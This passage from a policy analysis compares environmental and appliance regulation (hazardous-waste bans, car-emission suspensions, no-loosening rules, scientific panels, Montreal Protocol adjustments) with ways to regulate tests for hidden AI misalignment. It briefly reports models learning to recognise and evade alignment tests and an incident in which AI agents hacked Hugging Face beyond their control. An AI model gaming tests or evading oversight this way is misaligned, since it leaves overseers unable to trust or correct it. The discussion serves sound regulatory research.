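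Congress used a milder default for some wastes. It told the EPA to rank the hundreds of wastes already on the agency's list by hazard and volume and divide them into thirds. If the EPA had no standard ready for a waste in the first two thirds, companies could still send it to a landfill with modern liners after certifying that they had no practical way to treat it. That option ended in May 1990, when the full ban took effect for any listed waste that still had no standard.

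| Wastes | Deadline | What the EPA did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Published its rule the day before |
| Certain liquids and other highly hazardous wastes | 8 July 1987 | Published its rule that day |
| First third of the list | 8 August 1988 | Issued a rule on time, but without standards for some wastes |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Issued a rule on time, again with gaps |
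| Last third and everything left over | 8 May 1990 | Issued its rule that day |

The EPA therefore met every deadline, though not always in full. It also postponed some of the bans by up to two years, as the statute allowed, because the country had too few treatment plants.

The same statute gave the EPA six months to set treatment standards for wastes it identified as hazardous after 1984, but no ban took effect if the agency was late. In March 1990 the EPA brought a large group of wastes containing toxic organic chemicals under the law. It set treatment standards for them in September 1994, four years after they were due. The default ban probably explains much of the difference between this delay and the EPA's record on the earlier wastes, but it may have worked partly by drawing staff time away from deadlines that carried no ban.

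The default worked by giving companies a reason to want prompt regulation. A chemical manufacturer that might normally welcome a slow regulator would have nowhere to send its waste if the rules were delayed. The ban was also believable because incinerators and chemical treatment already existed. The EPA based its standards on the "best demonstrated available technology", a formula similar to the one in the air pollution cases.

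Haste or industry pressure weakened some of the work. The 1990 rule let companies dilute certain wastes until they were no longer corrosive or flammable, the properties that made them legally hazardous. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit struck down part of this rule because toxic chemicals could remain in the diluted waste. Congress reversed the court for some wastewaters in 1996. An AI developer could similarly train a model until it passes a test without fixing the underlying fault.

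### Targets beyond existing technology

The Clean Air Act of 1970 went further and set a target that no car on the market could meet. Emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars had to fall by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. Manufacturers faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car they sold that didn't meet the limits. The EPA could suspend the limits for one year, but only if the manufacturer had tried in good faith to meet them and showed that the technology was unavailable. The suspension also had to be essential to the public interest, and the EPA could not grant it if a National Academy of Sciences study had found that the technology was available.

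The EPA refused in May 1972 to suspend the 1975 limits. Manufacturers challenged the refusal in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), and the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back to the agency. No test car had met the limits after being driven 50,000 miles, the distance the controls had to last. The EPA had predicted compliance by adjusting the manufacturers' data with its own assumptions. The court held that manufacturers had to prove the technology was unavailable, but once they had produced substantial data, the agency had to show that its prediction was reliable.

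The judges also reasoned that wrongly granting a suspension would mean somewhat dirtier cars for a year, while wrongly refusing one might stop production at a major manufacturer and put many people out of work. They doubted that the government would allow such a shutdown. If it relented at the last moment, a company that had spent heavily on compliance would have to compete with cheaper cars from companies that had not.

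In April 1973 the EPA granted the suspension and set interim limits at about half of what 1974 cars could emit. The agency and Congress then postponed the full limits several more times.

| Pollutant | Limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | Model year it took effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some cars |
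| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Phased in from 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

The law's deadlines were not met, but most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which manufacturers had not sold on ordinary cars when Congress passed the law. A duty limited to proven equipment would probably have achieved less. The interim limits also mattered because a manufacturer that was given more time still had to improve.

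Legislators could copy these suspension terms more easily than the 90% target. Inspectors could measure carbon monoxide emissions in grams per mile before anyone knew how to cut them by 90%. Nobody can measure misalignment that way, so a developer told to cut it by 90% would mostly improve its score on whichever test the regulator used.

### A fallback for alignment

A default rule has to be unpleasant enough that developers want the regulator to finish its work, but tolerable enough that the government will let it take effect. A ban on releasing any frontier model until someone can prove alignment would probably be too harsh for the government to allow, as the threat to close car factories was. Letting developers keep choosing their own tests would give them too little reason to want the regulator to finish.

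A middle option is feasible with present methods. Suppose the regulator has until a set date to list a validated test for hidden misalignment. If it lists none, developers could not publish the weights of new frontier models and could offer the models only through their own servers, where they can monitor use and withdraw a model. Outside testers would examine each model before release. As with the hazardous wastes, the rule could start with a milder stage in which a developer certifies that no suitable test exists and explains what it does instead.

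This fallback would affect some developers more than others. A developer that already keeps its weights private would lose little, and might even welcome a rule that restrained its open-weight competitors. The legislature would need to include a requirement that burdens both kinds of developer, such as a longer outside examination before each release.

The regulator might also approve a poor test just to keep the default from taking effect. So the law should set maximum error rates that a test must meet before it can be listed, and let the default take effect if no test meets them.

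The condition that triggers a default rule should be hard to dispute. "No test is on the public list by 1 March" is better than "the regulator has not completed an adequate review". Under a 2007 US law, if the Department of Energy did not finish a suitable rule on light bulbs by January 2017, shops could not sell bulbs producing less than 45 lumens per watt from January 2020. The department finished no such rule, but in 2019 it said the condition for the ban had not been met. A new administration took the opposite view in 2022, and full enforcement began in 2023.

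### Standards that can only become stricter

US law on the efficiency of household appliances combines regular reviews with a no-loosening rule. Within six years of issuing a standard, the Department of Energy must either propose a new one or formally determine that no change is needed. After such a determination, it must review the standard again within three years. Any new standard must achieve the greatest improvement that is technologically feasible and economically justified. The department may not raise the energy a product is allowed to use or lower its required efficiency.

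The main test of the no-loosening rule involved central air conditioners. In January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton administration, the department raised their minimum seasonal efficiency rating from 10 to 13. The Bush administration suspended the new standard before manufacturers had to meet it and replaced it in 2002 with a rating of 12. It argued that the higher standard had never taken effect, so there was nothing to weaken. In January 2004 a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the rule protected the standard from the time the department published it. The minimum of 13 applied from January 2006.

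A no-loosening rule without a default stops a regulator from weakening a standard but does not make it raise one. In 2020, states and campaign groups sued the department over missed deadlines for some 25 types of product, and a 2022 settlement set a new timetable. The old standards stayed in place until the department acted.

Officials have also relaxed the standards without changing the numbers. Congress limited showerheads to 2.5 gallons per minute in 1992. In 2020 the department decided that each nozzle of a multi-nozzle shower counted as a separate showerhead, so a shower with three nozzles could use 7.5 gallons per minute. The Biden administration restored the earlier definition, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered the department to repeal it. Also in 2020, the department created a class for dishwashers that finish a normal cycle within an hour, and no efficiency standard applied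 to it.

Attempts to loosen standards in 2025 were more direct. In May the department proposed to rescind or weaken standards for more than a dozen products, and efficiency advocates replied that the no-loosening rule forbade it. The same month, President Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling several recent rules, including standards for some gas water heaters and commercial refrigerators. The no-loosening rule did not prevent this because it binds the department, not Congress.

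A similar provision for alignment would therefore have to protect more than the pass mark. Otherwise a regulator could loosen the rules without lowering the mark, by redefining "frontier model", exempting models sold to businesses, or replacing the test questions with easier ones.

### Protecting a level of safety or a method

Appliance law can safely forbid regulators to loosen a limit on a refrigerator's electricity use, because engineers will still be able to measure that use in twenty years. An alignment test, however, may stop working within a year, and if the law forbade the regulator to drop it, developers could cite worthless passes as evidence of safety.

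The law should protect the level of safety and leave the regulator free to change the method. The European Union used wording of this kind in 2026, when it let the Commission limit some AI Act requirements for products that other safety laws already cover. Under recital 5, the Commission must ensure that the level of protection "is not reduced". But the recital does not define that level in numbers, so a court would struggle to tell whether the Commission had lowered it.

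For alignment tests, validators could express the level as the share of known faults that go undetected. Suppose the required test catches 80% of faulty models when the duty begins, so it misses 10 out of 50. Two years later, models have begun to recognise the test, and it catches 40%, missing 30 out of 50. A new test catches 60%, missing 20 out of 50.

| What the no-loosening rule protects | What the regulator may do | Faulty models missed |
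| --- | --- | --- |
| The original test | Keep the old test | 30 |
| The old test's present performance | Adopt the new test and treat 60% as the new minimum | 20 |
| The original level of safety | Adopt the new test and add other safeguards until a test catches 80% again | 20 before the other safeguards |

Protecting the original level is the best choice, because otherwise the required level would fall each time a test failed. The regulator could replace the test immediately, but it would have to compensate for the lost detection, for example by restricting what the model may do without human approval. Nobody could say exactly how many of the 20 faults such restrictions would make harmless. The restrictions would still give developers a reason to support better tests, since they would end once a test restored detection to 80%.

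The rule must also account for false alarms. A test that flagged every model would catch every fault but be useless, and a rule based only on detection would forbid the regulator to replace it. The regulator should be free to reduce false alarms as long as detection does not fall by more than the validators' margin of error.

Regulators also make mistakes, so one that can never loosen a strict standard may hesitate to adopt it while the science is young. The legislature could give each new standard a trial period of, say, two years before the no-loosening rule protects it. After that, the regulator could lower the level only if independent validators found that the original measurement had been wrong. For instance, if a test thought to catch 80% of faults had only ever caught 65%, the protected level would become 65%. The expense of meeting the standard would not be grounds for lowering it.

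## Scientific advisory panels

A regulator that keeps a list of accepted alignment tests needs someone to warn it when a test stops working. Governments often give this kind of job to a panel of outside scientists, but how they must respond to the panel's findings varies widely.

| Power | Example | What the government must do in response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish evidence | The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI | Nothing |
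| Advise a regulator | Opinions of the AI Act's scientific panel | Nothing |
| Advise a regulator that must explain any departure | The US Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee | Follow the advice or give reasons that a court can review |
| Start a formal procedure | Alerts from the AI Act's scientific panel | Assess the alert, then act on it or close it |

### Panels that publish evidence

The second International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026. According to The Irish Times' *You should freak out* (2026), about 100 experts guided it, and 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, back it. It sets out what scientists know and where they disagree. For instance, the experts disagree about whether losing control of AI could plausibly lead to outcomes as extreme as human extinction. The report makes no policy recommendations, and no government has to reply to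 it.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and may not prescribe policy. In September 2026 they published their first thematic brief, on the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They said the incident gave no assurance that people can reliably keep AI agents under control, and doubted that today's safeguards would work once agents could understand and plan around them, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

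The UN panel cannot require a developer to hand over records. Its brief gives figures of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, the same figures METR had published in August, so the panel probably relied on what OpenAI and its chosen investigators had already made public.

On the day the brief appeared, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control. dpa-AFX also reports a call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. Such an institution would have much more power than the current panel.

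Reports like these can still tighten a duty indirectly if the law refers to the state of the art. Once a widely supported report has concluded that models can recognise a certain kind of test, a developer that relies on such tests can hardly claim that the problem was unknown.

### The AI Act's panel of 60

Article 68 of the AI Act creates a scientific panel to help the AI Office and national authorities enforce the law. The panel's tasks include warning of systemic risks, advising on which models belong in the systemic-risk tier, and helping to develop methods for evaluating models' capabilities (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 68*). The evaluation task mentions capabilities but not alignment, though the list of tasks is not exhaustive. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also sought experts on misalignment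 and deceptive behaviour.

The EU AI Act's scientific panel could tell the AI Office that a new test for hidden misalignment is now part of the state of the art, which Article 55 requires developers to reflect in their evaluations. The Office could turn this advice into guidance or ignore it without explaining why.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission selects up to 60 members after a public call, for renewable two-year terms. It must appoint one to three nationals of each EU country and of each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that suitable people apply. At least four fifths of the members must come from these countries. The Commission appoints one of the members as chair on the panel's recommendation.

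Applications to the scientific panel closed in September 2025, and the Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began two months later. Most of the members work at universities. One member, Yoshua Bengio, also chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Agreement among the three bodies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had no members in common.

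### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. The alert must identify a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

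A majority of all members must support the alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting against, unless the panel adopts a procedure that treats silence as consent.

The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert, starting when the alert is complete. Before then, it can ask for more information. It then decides whether to demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or request measures to reduce the risk. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert. The Commission can also place the model in the systemic-risk tier, where the developer must meet the duties in Article 55.

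An alert may not lead to any of this. The AI Act's *Recital 163* describes alerts "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but under Article 90 the Commission only "may" use its powers, and a recital cannot turn that into a duty. The 2025 regulation requires the AI Office to give the panel reasons for refusing a request for information, but not for closing an alert. The Commission could add that requirement by amending its own regulation, without changing the AI Act.

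An alert can extend a duty to another model or prompt the Office to enforce a duty that already applies, but it cannot make a duty stricter. Suppose the panel found that every developer's tests missed the same kind of hidden misalignment. It could issue alerts about the models involved and recommend a better test, but the Office would decide whether developers had to use it.

There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert or a formal opinion. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, a web page last updated on 5 November 2026, lists neither. It records a special meeting on 9 October about the monitorability of models, AI systems that improve themselves, and incidents in which developers lost control of models. The panel may have sent an alert in confidence, since the 2025 regulation requires its secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations but does not clearly require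 it to publish alerts.

The AI Office has meanwhile used its own powers, making its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned the safety and security of models, including outside evaluations. The panel's alerts will matter most when the Office is slow to see a risk or reluctant to act on it.

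### A regulator that must explain itself

The US Clean Air Act gives scientists a different kind of influence. The EPA's administrator appoints seven people to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which reviews the national air quality standards on the same five-year cycle as the agency. The committee's recommendations are due about a year before the EPA must decide. The agency may reject them, but it must publish its reasons if its rule "differs in any important respect" from them, according to the 2026 judgment *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (FindLaw).

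In 2006 the EPA was revising its limits on fine particles, a pollutant that studies link to heart disease and early death. Its scientific advisory committee recommended cutting the yearly limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 13 or 14, but the EPA kept it at 15. The committee asked the agency to reconsider and then publicly questioned whether the administrator had properly considered its advice, according to Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009).

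States and environmental groups sued. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit judges accepted that they owed the EPA "an extreme degree of deference" on scientific data. They still sent the limit back, because the agency had not adequately explained how 15 protected the public with a margin of safety. The EPA had not properly dealt with evidence of harm from short-term exposure and of illness from long-term exposure. The judges also sent back the limits meant to protect visibility, which the committee had criticised, but upheld the EPA's decision to drop the yearly limit for coarse particles, which the committee had supported.

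The committee's advice gave the challengers a scientific case to set against the agency's, and the judges did not have to work out the right limit themselves. But the EPA did not lower the limit to 12 until December 2012, more than six years after it had rejected the committee's advice.

A duty to explain also helps scientists less when their advice mixes science with policy. In 2008 the EPA set the ozone limit at 0.075 parts per million, although the committee had unanimously recommended between 0.060 and 0.070. The D.C. Circuit upheld the public-health limit in *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013) because the EPA was entitled to choose the margin of safety, and the committee had not made clear whether it thought the science showed harm at 0.070 or simply preferred a wider margin.

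A panel on alignment tests should keep its findings separate from its recommendations, because a regulator would need evidence to reject a finding but could reject a recommendation by weighing the risks differently. For example, "This test misses half of the planted faults in current models" is a finding, while "Developers should not release models on the basis of this test" is a recommendation because it depends partly on how much risk the public should accept.

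### Changing the advice by changing the advisers

A government that dislikes a committee's advice can also replace the committee. In October 2017, EPA administrator Scott Pruitt barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He said this would make the committees more independent. The ban excluded many university researchers but still allowed scientists with industry funding to serve. Federal courts ruled against it in 2020.

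Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, replaced most of the Clean Air committee in 2018 and disbanded a separate panel of specialists who had advised it on particle pollution. In 2019 the new committee told the EPA that it lacked some of the expertise it needed and asked for the specialists back. The agency gave it a pool of consultants instead. The committee then split over whether to keep the limit of 12 micrograms, and in December 2020 the EPA kept it.

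The disbanded specialists had met anyway, without the agency, and recommended a limit of 8 to 10. In March 2021 the Biden administration dismissed the whole committee and appointed a new one. The new members all favoured a lower limit, with a majority recommending 8 to 10 and a minority 10 to 11. In 2024 the EPA chose 9.

New studies appeared between the two reviews, so membership alone does not explain the change in advice. But the disbanded specialists had reached the same range in 2019, using much the same evidence that had divided the official committee, so the choice of members probably made a large difference.

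The Trump administration dismissed the committee again in January 2025 and later asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel the limit of 9. The court refused in 2026. The EPA can still change the limit, but it has to make a new rule, consult the committee and explain any important disagreement with it. That last requirement may be easy to meet if the administration has appointed the committee itself.

The 2025 regulation gives members of the AI Act's panel some protection, because it lets the Commission end their membership if they resign or break the rules on independence or confidentiality, but not if their advice is unwelcome. The 2025 call adds a vaguer ground, that a member can no longer contribute effectively. However, all 60 terms end together in about June 2028, and the Commission decides which to renew, so it could replace the whole panel then without dismissing anyone.

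The panel also depends on the AI Office in its daily work. The Office helps run the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the members who lead each task and pays them only if the AI Office requested the work, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are unpaid. The rules protect the panel from developers better than from the regulator it is supposed to push to act.

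### Independence costs access

Developers hold much of the information that a panel on alignment needs. Their staff know how they trained a model, which tests it failed during development and what they changed afterwards. Outside researchers often see only the finished product and a published summary. A strict rule against ties to developers excludes many of the people who understand these systems best, but a loose one lets developers help write the advice on how strictly to regulate them.

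The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Under the 2025 regulation, they may not work for a provider during their term or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Candidates must declare jobs, consultancies, research support and public positions from the past five years, as well as patents, relevant interests of close relatives, and current shareholdings worth more than €10,000 in any one company. If a candidate declares an interest, the Commission can reject them, or appoint them but exclude them from certain discussions, votes or drafting work.

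The call sets no cooling-off period, so somebody who left a developer the week before applying could be eligible, subject to the Commission's assessment. Two of the panel's members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, are former OpenAI employees. Recent employees bring knowledge of how current models work, but former employees may also keep shares in the company, and some may hope to return.

The rules are less clear about organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, co-founded Apollo Research, which tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 for signs of misalignment. A testing organisation's contract with a developer does not necessarily count as its employee's contract. The declaration form covers support for a candidate's research organisation, so the Commission and the public should at least learn of such ties.

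The Commission also buys expertise from outside the panel. Late in 2025 it awarded contracts to METR, Epoch AI and EquiStamp, a US company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, to support its work on loss of control. The Irish Times reports that METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Those relationships are a possible conflict of interest, but they also gave METR much of the knowledge that makes it useful.

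### Access rights

The most direct remedy is to give independent experts a right to developers' information without requiring a commercial relationship. The AI Act's panel has a limited version. If at least a third of the panel agrees (20 of 60 members), the member leading a task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request documents from a developer. The member must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The Office then has two weeks to weigh the request against the protection of trade secrets, and it can refuse.

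Only the lead member and the two colleagues assigned to the task may read what the developer hands over. If they find evidence of hidden misalignment, they must persuade at least 28 other members to vote for an alert without showing them the documents. Members who start work on an alert themselves face another obstacle. Only a lead member appointed by the secretariat can request information, so these members apparently have to be appointed before they can ask.

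These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they could be looser without much extra risk. For example, the Office could let every member who has signed the confidentiality declaration read a summary in a secure room before voting. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, and a member who did this would learn much more than one who read the developer's account of its own tests.

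Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has gained access to them mostly through developers' cooperation. It published its tests of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model within six days. The EU AI Act Newsletter summarises Farrell's argument that this approach relies on developers' goodwill, and that Europe should combine similar technical skill with its legal powers and a stronger scientific panel. A legal right of access matters even if it is rarely used, because a developer can stop cooperating with testers whose findings it dislikes.

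### Recruiting from developers without giving them a vote

A regulator could also borrow a developer's engineers for a year or two. A cooling-off period would keep them away from decisions about their employer, and perhaps stop them from returning to it immediately afterwards. But a long period would deter applicants, and an engineer's knowledge of frontier models may be out of date within a year. A more sensible rule would let the engineers start at once on general work, such as designing tests, but exclude them from judging their employer's models. There seems to be no good evidence yet on how well this works for AI.

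Some evidence on conflicts of interest comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, whose advisory committees vote on new drugs. In 2006 Peter Lurie and colleagues published a study of 221 committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant had disclosed a conflict. Excluding these people would not have reversed the result of any vote in the study. In Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study, which covered 1997 to 2011, advisers with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review tended to favour it, but those with ties to several competing companies did not.

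If the same pattern holds for AI, an evaluator that works with several rival developers is a safer judge of one company's model than a consultant who works only for that company. Working with rivals would be less of a safeguard when a panel advises on how strict a duty should be, because the rivals may all want a weak one.

Declarations of interest are not enough to prevent biased advice. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers who earned more when the people they advised guessed too high gave more exaggerated advice after disclosing this incentive, and those people did not discount the advice enough. Excluding an adviser from the relevant vote is therefore safer than publishing a declaration and relying on readers to allow for the bias.

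Developers' staff can also contribute without joining a panel. Any three members of the AI Act's panel can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with outside parties, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. Engineers could explain how a test behaves on their models, and other experts could dispute what they said. The Montreal Protocol's technical panels include industry experts as members.

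### Dissents and staggered terms

A panel of 60 will rarely agree on whether an alignment test is good enough. If it publishes only a majority view or a compromise, the regulator learns little about how strong the evidence is. Published dissents would help, as long as each side says what evidence would change its mind. The 2025 regulation requires the panel's opinions to be published but doesn't mention dissents, so the panel would have to provide for them in its rules of procedure.

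Dissents also give a reluctant regulator an excuse to leave a rule unchanged. In 2020 the EPA could keep its limit on fine particles by adopting the reasoning of the committee members who supported keeping it. In 2024 both sides of the committee wanted a lower limit, and the ranges they published showed the agency how much they disagreed. A panel on alignment could similarly publish each member's estimate of an existing test's detection rate, which would show whether even the sceptics thought the test should be dropped.

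Fixed terms protect members only if a government cannot replace them all at once. The Commission could appoint a third of the AI Act's panel each year to three-year terms, so that new leadership would inherit most of the panel. The Commission would be slower to remove members whose knowledge had become outdated, but it could add specialists for particular tasks.

The most useful change would be to give the AI Act's panel the same role in scheduled reviews that the Clean Air committee has. If the AI Office had to review its accepted alignment tests every year, the panel could make its recommendations first, and the Office would have to follow each one or publish its reasons for not doing so within, say, two months. The Office would still make the final decision, but it could no longer leave a test shown not to work in place without explaining why.

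## The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have tightened its limits several times without asking national parliaments to ratify each change. The treaty covers chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In the 1970s scientists discovered that these chemicals can destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation linked to skin cancer and cataracts. The treaty first limited five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, and later came to cover nearly 100 substances. The UN Environment Programme reports that annual production of the controlled chemicals fell from more than 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 tonnes by the end of 2010.

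### From assessment to binding limit

The Protocol limits how much of the ozone-depleting substances each country may produce and consume, and governments pass the limits on to companies. Article 6 of the consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), requires the parties to assess the controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts on science, the environment, technology and economics. The panels report within a year of being convened.

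Article 2(9) then lets the parties adjust the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers.

1. The treaty's secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. At the meeting, the parties make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote as a last resort.
3. The UN notifies every party of the decision. Six months later, unless the decision sets another date, it binds them all, including any that voted against it. No country has to ratify it.

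The parties adopted their 2018 adjustment in Quito on 9 November. The UN notified governments on 21 December, and the change took effect on 21 June 2019, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). The formal procedure took about 13 and a half months from the deadline for proposals, not including the experts' earlier work.

A country that dislikes an adjustment can leave the treaty on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years, but the remaining parties must then ban trade with it in the controlled chemicals. Both the majority and the dissenting country therefore have reason to avoid a forced vote, which may be why the parties have apparently adopted every adjustment by consensus.

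If the parties cannot agree on an adjustment, the existing schedule continues. For most chemicals, that schedule already contains future cuts, so a government that blocks a stricter timetable cannot keep its present limit for long. The 1987 text, reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), also protected its largest cut against reversal. From July 1998, CFC consumption could not exceed half its 1986 level unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Adopting a stricter limit also required two-thirds of the parties, but they had to represent only half of consumption.

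### Who controls the vote

Weighting votes by consumption favoured rich countries, which used most of the CFCs. Together they could block any adjustment, no matter how many developing countries wanted it. The parties replaced this rule in the London Amendment, which UNEP's *Annex II* (1990) reproduces. An adjustment now needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

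Suppose 80 developing countries and 40 others vote. An adjustment needs 80 votes, including at least 41 from the developing countries and 21 from the others. The developing countries could reach 80 votes by themselves, but they would still need 21 of the others to agree.

Developing countries that used little of the chemicals also had ten extra years to meet the main limits. The London Amendment created a fund, paid for mainly by richer countries, to cover the agreed extra costs of compliance. A developing country outvoted on a later limit could therefore expect help paying to meet it.

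A treaty on AI would face a harder version of the voting problem. If votes depended on the amount of computation used in training, the United States and China would probably control the outcome. If each country had one vote, governments with no frontier developers could bind those that had them, which neither the United States nor China is likely to accept. A double majority might be a reasonable compromise, but if only two countries belonged to the group with frontier developers, a majority of that group would require both, so each would have a veto.

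### What an adjustment can change

An adjustment can change the limits and dates for a listed chemical. To add a new chemical, the parties must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted the London Amendment in June 1990, adding more CFCs and two industrial solvents. The Community approved the amendment in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) and noted that all its member states should ratify it too. The amendment came into force in 1992, according to UNEP's timeline. Ratification can take much longer. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. The United States ratified that amendment in October 2022.

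An adjustment can also correct the way the treaty measures harm. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, its effect per tonne compared with that of CFC-11. For each group of chemicals, a country's calculated level of production is

L = m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + …,

where m is the number of tonnes of each chemical and p its ozone-depleting potential. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-12 (potential 1.0) and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 (potential 0.8) has a level of 140. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, with the same weights.

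In 1995 the parties lowered the ozone-depleting potential of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, as UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. This did not loosen the limit, because methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group and its limit is a percentage of past use, so the new potential applied to both past and current use. In a group with several chemicals, correcting one chemical's potential would change which one a country had most reason to cut first.

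### CFCs from a 50% cut to a phase-out

The 1987 treaty froze CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then required a 20% cut from July 1993 and a 50% cut from July 1998. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end consumption by 2000. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) commits them to reviewing the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the end date to 1996. These adjustments bound all parties from 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

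The table gives the limits for richer countries as a percentage of 1986 consumption.

| Year | 1987 treaty | After London (1990) | After Copenhagen (1992) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The London adjustment replaced the 20% cut due in July 1993 with a much larger one in 1995, so its limit for 1994 is weaker than the original treaty's. Over the seven years from 1994 to 2000, the 1987 treaty would have let a country consume 4.85 times its 1986 amount. The London schedule would have allowed 2.45 times that amount, and the Copenhagen schedule allowed 0.5 times. Together, the two adjustments cut permitted consumption over those years by about nine-tenths, apart from exempted uses.

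New evidence explains much of the acceleration. By 1988 scientists had firmly linked CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole. In 1989 the treaty's technology panel judged that countries could cut CFC use by at least 95% by 2000, and in 1991 it found that richer countries could eliminate nearly all of it between 1995 and 1997. The parties' end dates followed these estimates closely. Governments might eventually have cut CFCs by more than 50% without Article 2(9), but they would have needed a new round of ratifications each time.

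### The 2007 acceleration for HCFCs

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also damage ozone, but less. The London Amendment called them "transitional substances" and required countries to report how much they made, but set no limits. Limits for richer countries followed in 1992. In 1995 the parties decided that developing countries would freeze consumption at its 2015 level in 2016 and end it in 2040.

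That gave developing countries a reason to expand before 2015, since a higher starting level would mean a higher limit afterwards. In 2007 the parties adopted an earlier baseline and a faster schedule in UNEP's *Decision XIX/6*.

| For developing countries | Before 2007 | After the 2007 adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 2015 level | Average of 2009 and 2010 |
| Freeze | 2016 | 2013 |
| Cuts before the end date | None | 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 |
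| End date | 2040 | 2030, with 2.5% a year on average for servicing until 2040 |

For richer countries, the main change was a 75% cut by 2010 instead of 65%. The parties also agreed that the fund would have "stable and sufficient" money to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs. The technology panel had reported on possible HCFC measures beforehand, but the parties might not have agreed to a faster schedule without the money, even with evidence that it was feasible.

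Adjustments can also loosen a control. In 2018 the parties kept the small remaining allowance of HCFCs the same size but let countries use it for servicing fire protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns, as well as for servicing old refrigerators and air conditioners. They also allowed themselves to approve further essential uses. UNEP's *Decision XXX/2* bases the change on the technology panel's finding that some of these needs would continue after 2020, and asks the panel to report on alternatives in 2023 and 2027.

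UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Five of those meetings took place in the first ten years, when substitutes were improving quickly and most limits were still far from zero.

### Engineers who judge the substitutes

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its committees advise the parties on how soon industry can do without each chemical. Many of their members have been engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals. Independence rules like those for the AI Act's scientific panel would have excluded many of these engineers.

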